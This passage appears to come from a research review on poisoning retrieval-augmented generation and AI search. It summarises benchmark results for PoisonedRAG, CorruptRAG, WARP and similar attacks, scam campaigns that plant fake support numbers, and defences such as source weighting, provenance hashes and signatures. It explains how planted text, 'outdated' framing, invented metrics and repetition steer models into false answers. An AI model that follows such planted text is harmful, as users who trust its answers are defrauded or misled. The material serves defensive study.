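| Planted instruction, black-box | False answer | 94% | 16% | 8% |
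| CorruptRAG-AS | False answer | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | False answer | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Jamming, model-written passage | Refusal | 87% | 5% | 4% |
| Jamming, automated search | Refusal | 59% | 1% | 1% |
| AgentPoison | Refusal on a trigger | 99% | 5% | 3% |
| BadRAG | Refusal on a trigger | 35% | 1% | 1% |
| Phantom | Refusal on a trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Baolei Zhang, the first author, also led the CorruptRAG study, so the paper's claims about CorruptRAG deserve a careful check. With five correct texts added to the knowledge base, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded on 5% to 18% of targets across the five question sets and did worse than PoisonedRAG on four of them. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 47% to 66%. These results contradict the summary of findings, where Zhang and colleagues name CorruptRAG-AS as an attack that keeps a high success rate when the knowledge base holds more correct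 text. The claim fits CorruptRAG-AK better, and the main text of the paper credits that version.

Phantom's 0% success rate depends largely on the similarity measure, which operators choose for other reasons. When Zhang and colleagues ranked texts by dot product instead of cosine similarity, Phantom succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and BadRAG rose from 35% to 81% on Natural Questions. The dot product grows with the length of an embedding, so an attacker who can tune the text can raise its score by increasing the embedding's length as well as by changing its direction. Cosine similarity removes the advantage from length. With five correct texts added, however, Phantom scored 0% under the dot product too.

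Refusal rates can also include refusals that the attack didn't cause. With another retriever, ANCE, Phantom appeared to succeed on 35% of the questions even though ANCE returned none of Phantom's planted texts, so the model must have refused for other reasons. Shafran and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions that the clean system had answered.

### Why extra correct text helps

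Correct text can keep planted text out of the top-k, and it can contradict whatever planted text gets in. The benchmark's figures show both effects. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted. Adding five correct texts per question cut the planted share to 48%. On average, more than two of the five texts the model read were still planted, yet the attack succeeded only 11% of the time.

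With CorruptRAG-AK, a slightly lower share of the retrieved texts was planted (40%), but the attack succeeded 50% of the time. Its passages describe the correct answer as outdated, which also gives the model a reason to discount the added texts. CorruptRAG-AS uses the same argument, but other texts outranked most of its passages, which made up only 7% of the retrieved texts.

Zou and colleagues had found a much higher success rate, 76%, for PoisonedRAG with two planted texts among five. They used different models, which may account for some of the gap, but the clean texts also differed. When Zhang and colleagues checked the original Natural Questions collection, they found that retrieval returned only one text supporting the correct answer for most questions. The two planted texts may therefore often have outnumbered the texts that supported the correct answer.

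The benchmark probably overstates what an operator could gain from adding extra texts, because Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write them for the exact questions under attack. They also put the target question at the top of each text, as the attacker does to get a text retrieved. To do the same, an operator would have to know which questions to protect and what the correct answers are. A staff handbook might state the notice period for parental leave once or twice, and its editors are unlikely to add five more pages that each begin with an employee's question about it.

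### Why PoisonedRAG scored lower than in its own paper

PoisonedRAG reached 97% on Natural Questions in the original study and 62% in the benchmark, although Zhang and colleagues used the original code. Retrieval doesn't explain the difference, since 96% of the retrieved texts were planted in both studies. The original experiment used Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available, so nobody can repeat it exactly.

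Much of the gap seems to come from the model that writes the false passages. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, which often failed to produce a convincing passage within the allowed attempts. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, success rose to 84% with the same model answering. The answering model matters too. With passages by GPT-4.1 mini, success was 73% against GPT-4o mini and 63% against GPT-4. The black-box attack did not exceed 85% with any combination in this test, so the two models may not explain the whole gap. The studies also used different target questions and scoring methods.

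Zhang and colleagues generated the poisoned text with GPT-4o mini instead of the stronger GPT-4.1 to save money across 15 datasets. They estimated that attacking Natural Questions would cost $10 with GPT-4o mini and $96 with GPT-4.1, or about a dollar for each of the 100 target questions. That price would hardly deter a real attacker, so the 62% is a low estimate of what PoisonedRAG could do against that system.

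### Retriever, depth and copies

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (June 2026), Pereira, Maia and colleagues tested 432 configurations of a RAG system, varying the question set, the retriever, the retrieval depth k, the number of databases, the method of splitting documents, and the model. They used 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Each planted passage opened with a sentence containing both the question and the false answer.

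They compared three retrievers. BM25, an older method, ranks texts by the words they share with the question, so an attacker can easily target it with a passage that repeats the question. The second retriever used embeddings, and the third followed links between related documents. Compared with BM25, the embedding retriever lowered the attack success rate by about 7 percentage points on average, and the link-based retriever by about 14. The choice of model mattered more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was about 17 points more vulnerable than Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which declined to answer more often.

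Retrieving five texts instead of two raised the chance of retrieving at least one planted passage by about 9 points. But the number of texts retrieved was not among the five strongest influences on attack success, the weakest of which changed it by only about 4 points. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that changing k, the number of texts retrieved, made little difference to most attacks on the original Natural Questions. With correct texts added, a larger k brought in more planted texts but generally didn't make the attacks more successful.

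These results fit together if exposure and success are kept apart:

P(success) = P(exposure) × P(success given exposure)

A larger k can only raise the first factor, but it can lower the second by bringing in texts that contradict the planted one. In the parental-leave example, the false page X ranks first. With k = 1, the model receives only X, while k = 2 adds the true policy. If X ranked third instead, the model would receive it only if k were at least 3.

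The effect of retrieving more passages (a larger k) depends on what else the retriever finds. Pereira and colleagues saw attack success rise with k mainly when retrieval was weaker. In the benchmark, both versions of CorruptRAG succeeded more often with a larger k when the knowledge base held five extra correct texts per question, presumably because their passages are designed to withstand contradiction. So an operator can't make a system safe just by raising or lowering k.

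Pereira and colleagues also tested a second database that copied the first. Adding a clean copy next to a poisoned one lowered attack success by about 4 points. If the copy was poisoned too, success was about 2 points higher than with a single poisoned database. Duplicating ordinary documents therefore gave far less protection than the custom-written texts in the benchmark. An independent second source may help more, because a copy will often automatically include an attacker's edits to the original file.

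### How the system reads what it finds

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) compared four RAG system designs, all using GPT-5 mini. Korn planted one CorruptRAG-AK document for each of 921 Natural Questions queries whose top ten results included a correct document before poisoning. The success rates below cover only questions that each system answered correctly without an attack.

| System | How it reads | Accuracy without attack | CorruptRAG-AK success | Median delay |
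|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG | Ten passages in one prompt | 92.0% | 81.9% | 6.4 s |
| Agentic RAG | Searches as often as it chooses | 92.4% | 43.8% | 11.0 s |
| Recursive language model | About 2,600 passages, in parts | 91.5% | 24.4% | 79.5 s |

The recursive system collects every passage from the Wikipedia articles that a broad search finds. The model then writes code to filter and compare the passages, and calls itself on smaller portions of them. This cut the attack's success rate to less than a third of that for simple RAG, but took about 12 times as long as simple RAG and about seven times as long as agentic RAG.

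Korn's experiment can't establish why the recursive system did better. One false document among 2,600 passages may have less influence than one among ten, or the system may be better at comparing sources. Most of these collections were too large for GPT-5 mini to read at once, so Korn couldn't give simple RAG the same material as a control.

The fourth system gave each document to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate. It answered only 56.6% of questions correctly without the attack, and the attack succeeded on 45.5% of those. Korn's version also differed from the published design, so this is weak evidence against debate in general.

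Korn also planted plainly worded false passages. When the retriever found them, they succeeded against simple RAG 49.3% of the time and against agentic RAG 14.9% of the time. An agent that can look for confirmation therefore handles ordinary errors fairly well. On questions where the retriever found both kinds of planted text, CorruptRAG-AK's wording raised the success rate by about 32 percentage points against simple RAG, 30 against agentic RAG and 8 against the recursive system. When agentic RAG gave a wrong answer, it repeated phrases from the attack, such as the claim that other sources are outdated, 63% of the time, compared with 34% for simple RAG.

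Agents are not always safer. Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptRAG-AK against several models acting as agents that retrieve solved examples from a memory of 10,000 entries. The attack succeeded on 51% to 94% of targets. They gave each planted entry the embedding of its target question, so the agent was almost certain to retrieve it.

Poisoning also succeeds less often in conversations. When Zhang and colleagues had a system rewrite the last question of a conversation using the earlier turns, PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-4o mini fell from 62% to 44% and CorruptRAG-AK's from 88% to 48%. The rewritten question matched the opening of the planted text less closely.

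Zhang and colleagues compared seven RAG designs on the original Natural Questions, and FLARE gave the attacker's false answers least often. PoisonedRAG succeeded against it 11% of the time and CorruptRAG-AK 12%. FLARE retrieves documents only when the model is unsure of its own answer, so it avoids poison largely by not reading the knowledge base. This works for public facts that the model learned in training, but it wouldn't help the employee asking about parental leave, because the model has no other source for a company's private policy.

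## Can AI search be steered by planting text on the open web?

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and posted it on his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship he had made up. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the claim. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot he tried that did not repeat it.

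The chatbots sometimes suggested that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and dev.ua reports that the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously afterwards. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said he ran the test after a tip that people were doing this all over the internet.

Germain's choice of topic made the test easier. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so a new page has hardly any competition. The chatbots probably found nothing that contradicted him. PoisonedRAG also did best when planted texts filled the search results. The test therefore shows little about questions that thousands of honest pages already answer.

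### Promotion, spam and deception

Website owners have long tried to rank higher in search engines. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the equivalent for AI answers. It means writing or arranging content so that an AI system is more likely to retrieve, summarise or cite it. Much of this is ordinary promotion, such as a restaurant putting its menu and opening hours in plain text, which helps both the restaurant and its customers. In its guide to GEO, Google (2026) recommends original, useful content and corrects common misconceptions.

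Google treats promotion as spam when it uses techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. Examples include hidden text, paid links that pass on ranking credit, and pages mass-produced to attract searches. An earlier version of the policy mentioned only attempts to rank highly, but on 15 May 2026 Google added attempts to manipulate the AI-written responses in its search engine. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that this clarified existing rules without adding new ones. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, but Google has to detect them first. The policy also doesn't apply to other companies' chatbots.

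Deception differs from spam because it depends on whether the author knowingly misleads people. A company that floods forums with accurate praise of its own product is spamming but not lying. Germain's article was a lie, but it used no hidden text, paid links or mass-produced pages. A system that filters out the usual signs of spam could let such an article through.

Honest businesses also have a reason to manipulate AI answers. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 34 studies, cites earlier work that compares their choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each business gains by manipulating the answers whatever its competitors do, but the answers get worse for everyone.

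### Fake support numbers

The best-documented harm comes from fake customer-service numbers. In September 2026, the company Vigilance Security described a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery, in which scammers publish false contact details for well-known companies. They plant the details in posts, PDFs, reviews and imitation help pages across forums, social networks, and university and government websites. A chatbot that finds the same number in several places may treat the repetition as confirmation. A customer who asks how to change a flight then gets the scammers' number without seeing the page it came from.

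The company found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and several large banks. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers to handle their request but charges far more than the official rate. The researchers called some of the numbers, and Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that such conversations could lead to requests for card details.

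Vigilance Security sells protection against such threats, and IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions that the company's count is not an independent census. The 374 are the brands that scammers target, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots give out a false phone number or how many people call one.

The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. By their account, Google replied that misleading AI answers fall outside its reward programme for security flaws, and OpenAI closed the report because the results were not reproducible. Chatbot answers vary between attempts, which makes such reports hard to check, but scammers can make money even if their phone number appears only some of the time.

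Dark Sourcery was not the first such campaign. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape described scammers who planted false airline numbers, and Gizmodo reported that such numbers turned up in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found scam numbers in searches for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support. Those scammers targeted people who wanted to report a fraud and were therefore already worried and in a hurry.

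A few losses have become public, but nobody has published a reliable total. Particle News' *Google's AI Search Surfaced Scam Support Numbers, Prompting Company Action*, which summarises other outlets' reports, mentions a customer of the Indian delivery service Swiggy who lost more than $3,400 after calling a number Google displayed. A man looking for the cruise line Royal Caribbean noticed bogus charges in time. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* also describes a man who found fraudulent charges on his card the next morning, though some of these accounts may concern the same person.

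Governments have different aims from fraudsters. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* describes hostile actors using chatbots to spread disinformation, and gives the example of Pravda, a Russian propaganda network researched by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The network's effect on what people believe is much harder to measure than the loss from a fraudulent card payment.

### Deep-research agents and the pages they share

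A deep-research agent is an AI system that breaks a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. An attacker can't predict the searches, because the agent writes them and they change from run to run. Reading widely also seems like good protection against a single false page, and *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested whether it is.

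The three Cornell Tech researchers asked three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel an internet contract. They chose topics that people often consult forums about and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users supply the content. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-written page that appeared for two or more questions, and OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 different questions. An attacker therefore only needs to add a comment to a page the agents already find, rather than guess their searches or get a new page to rank. The researchers call this attack WARP.

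The researchers tested WARP without changing anything on the live web. Whenever the chosen page appeared in the results, software between the agent and the search engine added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the page's search snippet. In one run, the planted words promoted a fictional Mexican restaurant near Austin. Co-STORM's report listed it among real restaurants, called it highly recommended and cited the Reddit thread.

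The table shows how often the invented name appeared in the reports. For the last column, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and the researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic.

| Agent | Altered snippet returned | Name in report, all runs | Name in report, if snippet returned | Name in report, if full thread returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% | 53% |
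| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% | 41% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% | 30% |

The third column is the product of the second and fourth. For Co-STORM, 0.61 × 0.51 is about 0.31. The study's headline range of 38% to 51% therefore applies only to runs in which the agent received the planted words, and the range for all runs is 22% to 37%. The abstract describes the 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this, but in the detailed results it is the share that mentioned the invented name. The altered page was cited more often, in 60% to 100% of the runs in which it was returned.

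Two features of the test favoured the attacker. The researchers chose each target page after seeing which pages the agents retrieved for these same questions, so a real attacker would probably reach fewer reports. They also assumed that the search engine would display the planted words in its snippet. The full-thread test didn't make that assumption, and its results suggest that the attack doesn't depend on it. In that test, the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents read. But the researchers made the attack harder by always putting their text at the end of the thread, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

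Results also varied by topic. When Co-STORM received the altered snippet, it mentioned an invented brunch restaurant 89% of the time but an invented cryptocurrency only 30% of the time, and STORM never mentioned the cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the target page, perhaps because health authorities and similar sites dominate the search results.

After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements recognised that people were already trying this on their forums and changed their rules. The researchers then ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums, mostly about substances that US regulators have not approved. The agent received the altered snippet for 99 questions, and 46 of its 460 reports (10%) named a compound that doesn't exist. The rate was lower than in the main test because the questions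 were more varied, so fewer of them led to the same page.

All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and newer models may be less likely to repeat planted claims. The researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial products without publishing false claims on the real web, so they could only count citations. They found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports pointed to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research. Luo and colleagues found no study among their 34 that tested a poisoning attack on a commercial deep-research product from start to finish.

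### Three defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to ignore user-written sites. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight of them in Co-STORM, which removed about two of the 15 citations in an average report. An automated grader's quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585. These small drops are weak evidence for the loss of quality described in the abstract. The researchers argue that the scores don't reflect the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible for a question about cancelling a contract, but they didn't measure that value. Blocking eight sites also leaves every other forum and wiki open to planted text.

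Another option is to have a language model screen pages before the agent uses them. Screening only user-written pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and screening every page would add 33% to 61%. The researchers calculated these increases but didn't measure how many planted texts the screening would catch.

The researchers did test detectors that need less computation and are based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text's wording is to a language model. These detectors can catch the strings of unrelated words that some attacks produce. WARP's planted text had lower perplexity than genuine comments because a language model had written it in smooth prose. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore discard real users' comments and keep the planted ones. Even if the detectors treated low perplexity as suspicious instead, the best one would pick out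 the planted text in only about 68% of pairs of one planted and one clean text, compared with 50% by guessing.

The last defence is to check the finished report for signs of manipulation. The researchers compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question, and found that these pairs were more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same topic. They conclude that such filtering doesn't work. That comparison is lenient, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more anyway. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between two clean reports on the same question. In practice, an operator under attack has no clean report to use as a reference.

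### What repeated searching changes

As Korn's comparison showed, an agent that can search several times is harder to mislead than simple RAG. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two newer models the same collection of web pages through either a single search or repeated searches. Both models recommended invented brands less often when they could keep searching.

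Attackers can respond by planting the confirmation too. Bi and colleagues mixed 770 poisoned pages into 72,039 real ones and presented each false claim about an invented brand in three ways: as a bare assertion, as part of a natural-looking guide or ranking, and with apparent support such as ratings, certificates and test reports. They put 120 shopping questions to ten models and counted how often a model recommended the invented brand after seeing it.

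With the third kind of page, the models recommended the brand 32–69% of the time. An instruction to beware of manipulated evidence lowered the range to 19–60%. Across all ten models, warned agents recommended the brand 29% of the time after bare assertions and 39% after pages with apparent support. The warning also increased token use by about a quarter on average and made the answers slightly less useful.

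In Bi and colleagues' experiments, agents rarely checked the false claim, even when warned. Warned agents obtained independent evidence about the brand in only 17% of the runs in which they had seen it, compared with 2% for unwarned agents. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads an agent to correct itself, but warned agents dropped the brand in 17 of the 23 runs in which they first accepted the claim and then found independent evidence. The sample is small, but it suggests that making agents check more often could help.

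An attacker can also influence what the agent looks for. Luo and colleagues invented five products in each of 20 categories, such as portable power stations, and wrote web pages that made one product in each category clearly the best. The attacker could add three pages to promote the third-best product. One was an otherwise sensible buying guide that didn't name the product but introduced a made-up measure of quality, supposedly overlooked by most reviewers. The other two covered this measure and showed the attacker's product far ahead on it. In most runs, the agent searched for the measure by name.

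This attack made the third-best product the agent's top choice in 16% of runs, and in 28% when there were fewer honest pages. Three pages that only praised the product did so in 0% and 6% of runs, respectively. Honest reviews contradict a claim that a mediocre product is the best, but no honest page discusses a measure that the attacker has just made up, so the attacker's pages face little competition, as in the case of the hot-dog-eating journalists.

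In a test of two models, telling the agents to rely only on claims with several independent sources cut the attack's success rate from 20% to 9%. It also made the agents so cautious that, without an attack, they picked the best product in only 86% of runs, down from 100%. A detector for hidden instructions had no effect because the planted pages contained none.

True statements can mislead an agent too. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added documents that correctly answered a slightly different question from the one the agent was asked. For example, an agent asked which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture might find a true account of the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. In the parental-leave example, an accurate page about the notice period for unpaid leave could also mislead the agent.

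Across three models and four sets of questions, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 at most. One model improved on one set, apparently because it used the extra documents as clues. An agent gave the neighbouring question's answer 21% of the time, and 14% when told to check exactly what each piece of evidence supports. Fact-checking the documents wouldn't help, since they contain no errors. A seller could exploit this by publishing an accurate page for a product that closely matches what people ask for but fails one requirement.

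Real attackers can also change their methods when a defence starts to work. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this over three rounds. A language model compared successful and failed attacks, rewrote its strategies and kept the best ones, while the defending agent received descriptions of the strategies discovered so far. The tests used five models and three sets of questions that take several facts to answer. The software inserted a forged document directly into the search results.

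The evolving attacks disrupted 60% to 65% of answers on average, even when the defender knew the current strategies. AuthChain, the one-document attack described earlier, disrupted 38% under the same condition. But Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model either accepts the forged evidence or gives up because the sources conflict. Averaging their third-round results across the five models and three question sets shows that models accepted the forged evidence about 17% of the time and gave up about 48% of the time. They accepted AuthChain's forged evidence more often, about 24% of the time. The evolving attacks would therefore be more useful for keeping a question unanswered than for promoting a product.

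## How should a system judge which sources to trust?

A document can closely match a question without being genuine or correct, so an operator can consider four properties. Relevance is whether the document bears on the question. Authenticity is whether it really comes from the person or organisation named as its source. Reliability is how often that source is right. Truth is whether a particular claim in the document is correct.

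In the parental-leave example, a document can pass three of these checks and fail the fourth:

| Document | Relevant | Authentic | Reliable source | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The canteen's own menu | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A correct summary that a well-informed colleague posts under the HR department's name | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A correct forum post by a colleague who usually gets policies wrong | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
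| HR's own page, still showing last year's notice period | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The employee only needs the answer to be true, but a system can rarely check that directly. It has to infer truth from the other properties, and an attacker can try to fake each of them.

### How models treat source labels

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether language models consider the source when two texts disagree. The researchers built 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, buildings and companies, so no model could know the answer from training. Each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed the claims to invented sources, such as a fictional town's civil registry or a random username, and gave them to 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

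They measured how much the source labels changed the answer:

preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 55% without sources, and 70% when version A comes from a government agency and version B from a social media user. Its preference for the government source is 15 percentage points. Every pair appeared in both orders because models often favour an answer based on its position.

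When facts conflicted, all 13 models favoured a version with a named source over one without. Overall, they ranked governments above newspapers, and both above individuals. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's direct answer about which source was more credible contradicted its choices between conflicting facts.

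None of the sources existed, so the models could judge them only by their labels. An attacker can label a false claim "Civil Registry" as easily as a researcher can, which helps explain why AuthChain's invented endorsements worked.

Repetition could reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against a competing version from social media and changed how that version appeared:

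| Social media version | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the text | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single copy | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same text twice | 30.0 points |

The number of copies of a claim affected the models' choices far more than the number of people behind it. When the social media version appeared twice, all 13 models switched to it, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared a single copy, the models still favored the government source.

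### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between sources can be good evidence, but only if they reached their conclusions separately. For a question with two possible answers, probability theory gives a simple rule:

odds that a claim is true = prior odds × p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × …

Each p is the share of the time that one of the sources is right, and the rule holds only if the sources make their mistakes independently. With even prior odds, a source that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. A post that is right 60% of the time gives only 1.5 to 1. Six such posts give 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, if they are independent. If five of them copied the first, all six together still give only 1.5 to 1.

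If the six posts contradict the better source and are independent, the odds narrowly favor the posts, by 11.4 to 9. If the posts are copies, the odds favor the better source by 9 to 1.5, or 6 to 1.

Even a 5% chance that all six posts came from one origin lowers their combined odds from 11.4 to about 3.1. The drop is this large because six independent posts of this quality would all agree only about 5% of the time, while copies always agree, so unanimity among mediocre sources is a reason to suspect copying.

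A system should count a claim's independent origins instead of the pages that repeat it. Shared mistakes, shared phrasing and links to the same original all suggest copying, but a language model can easily hide shared phrasing by rewording one claim six times. Attackers can also fake independent support within a single page, as Lu and colleagues did with ToxicRAG's list of institutions.

Simply telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained one small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, to give the same answer with and without repetition. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise:

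0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's, and the teacher's input never includes the repeated text. The first term preserves the original source preferences, and the second trains the student to ignore the extra copy.

This training, combined with a prompt to consider the sources, cut the effect of repeating an unattributed claim that contradicted a government source from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The fix also worked on source types that were not in the training data.

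However, the researchers tested the training on only one model, with multiple-choice questions about facts in neat tables, and they don't know whether it carries over to realistic documents. The student also inherits the teacher's ranking, so falsely labeling a source as governmental still works. After training, the result for two users with separate copies was closer to the result for two users sharing one copy. That is right if one user copied the other, but if they wrote independently, the model may discount real corroboration. Deleting duplicates before the model reads them carries the same risk if the system doesn't first check who wrote them.

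Knowledge from training only partly protects a model against false agreement. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, picked 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one test, simulated colleagues answered before the model did, and the model did markedly better when one of them gave the right answer than when all of them were wrong. False context misled models more when it was attributed to blogs, academic papers or well-known news outlets than when it was attributed to friends. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn helped fairly consistently, while asking it to reason step by step sometimes made things worse.

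### Approved lists and the open web

The crudest way to judge sources is an allowlist, a list of the only sources the system may use. It is quick to check and easy to explain, but it excludes good material. Even blocking a few user-written sites removed some of the research agent Co-STORM's citations.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off at Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic public information service about the European Union, while Iceland was preparing for a referendum on resuming accession talks. The service's AI system answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles written for the service and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged any source they considered unfit.

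| | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Reviews that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Of those, reviews that found the answer publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The first row compares different kinds of flags, because reviewers could flag curated articles only as out of date and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. The flags are also mostly individual opinions, since two reviewers flagged sources in the same answer only six times.

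The case for the open web is stronger than it looks from the 35% of reviewed web answers that had flagged sources. Reviewers found that roughly 93% of the other 65% answered the question. So about 61% of web answers had no flagged source and answered the question, more than the 48.5% of curated reviews that found an answer. But a reader can't tell which web answers those are, because the ones with flagged sources were not significantly worse on fluency, scope or whether they addressed the question.

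The advantage of the curated collection was that its failures were visible, because the model usually told the user when the collection lacked material. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so newer ones would probably have closed part of the gap. A service could search its own articles first and turn to the web only when they fall short, clearly marking which kind of source it used.

The operator has to enforce an allowlist of trusted domains in the search software, because asking the model in the prompt to use those domains has little effect. Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions with and without a list of trusted domains in the prompt. The list raised the share of citations to those domains only from 12% to 21%.

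An attacker can get around an enforced list by publishing on an approved site. The Icelandic news site Vísir, which most of the public considers politically independent, also publishes opinion pieces by readers. Every Vísir page that the reviewers flagged as untrustworthy was one of these pieces. A list that approves whole domains can't separate them from the newsroom's work. The Dark Sourcery scammers exploited the same weakness by planting phone numbers on university and government websites.

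### Provenance records and signatures

Provenance is the record of where a document came from, who wrote it and who changed it. The test system built on UK building regulations used a simple form of provenance check. Its list of approved documents included a hash for each one, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. A filter withheld the text of every document whose hash was not on the list.

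This caused no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions in the configuration He used. But the filter never checked a document's claims, so it could not distinguish a planted amendment from a genuine one that nobody had registered yet.

The filter also missed text that the system had derived from its documents. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model in 14 of the 16 cases where this could be measured. The system had built a graph of linked facts from its documents, and the descriptions in that graph carried no record of their origin. Poisoned text could reach the model the same way. A system therefore needs to record the source of anything it derives from a document, including summaries and cached answers, or delete that material when the operator rejects the document.

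A digital signature provides stronger proof of authenticity. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed that exact file. Einarsson and colleagues mention Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, as one way to carry such information and show it to readers.

A RAG system has to check a file's signature before splitting the file into chunks, because a signature on the whole file can't verify a chunk on its own. It then has to store a link from each chunk to the verified original. Checking signatures would expose page X if it falsely carried HR's name. It would not catch an outdated page from HR, or a false page signed by someone who had stolen HR's key or was authorized to use it. A system that rejects everything unsigned would also lose much of the open web.

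### Scores learned from agreement and feedback

An operator can also estimate how often each source is right. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, developed RA-RAG, which does this without human fact-checkers:

1. The system asks every source the same set of test questions and starts by giving all sources equal weight.
2. It takes a weighted vote on the answer to each question.
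3. It scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answers, ignoring questions the source couldn't answer.
4. It turns the scores into new weights and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

A source with an estimated reliability of w gets a weight of N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources. In one example, the question was when a television series would return, and there were six sources. Two with reliability of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, one with reliability of 0.89 gave the correct date of November 2017, and the other three had no answer. The first two have a combined weight of about 1.5 and the third has a weight of 4.3, so the correct date wins, whereas a simple majority vote would have chosen the wrong one.

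RA-RAG's estimates for real sources came fairly close to the fact-checkers' verdicts. Hwang and colleagues collected claims by two politicians and an account on X that shares breaking news. The fact-checkers' verdicts put the shares of correct claims at 17%, 61% and 74%, and RA-RAG estimated 18%, 54% and 66%. It did best where many other sources covered the same claims. The researchers warn that specialised topics have too few references to check against, and most company policies would have the same problem.

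The voting formula doesn't account for copying. Given one source that is right 90% of the time and six that are right 60% of the time, it gives the first a weight of 5.3 and each of the others 3.2. Any two of the weaker sources that agree can therefore outvote the better one, even if one copied the other. An attacker with enough accounts could also raise their scores by having them agree on the test questions. A patient attacker can earn a high score with one account, because a source that answers 199 of 200 test questions correctly and lies on the last still scores 99.5%.

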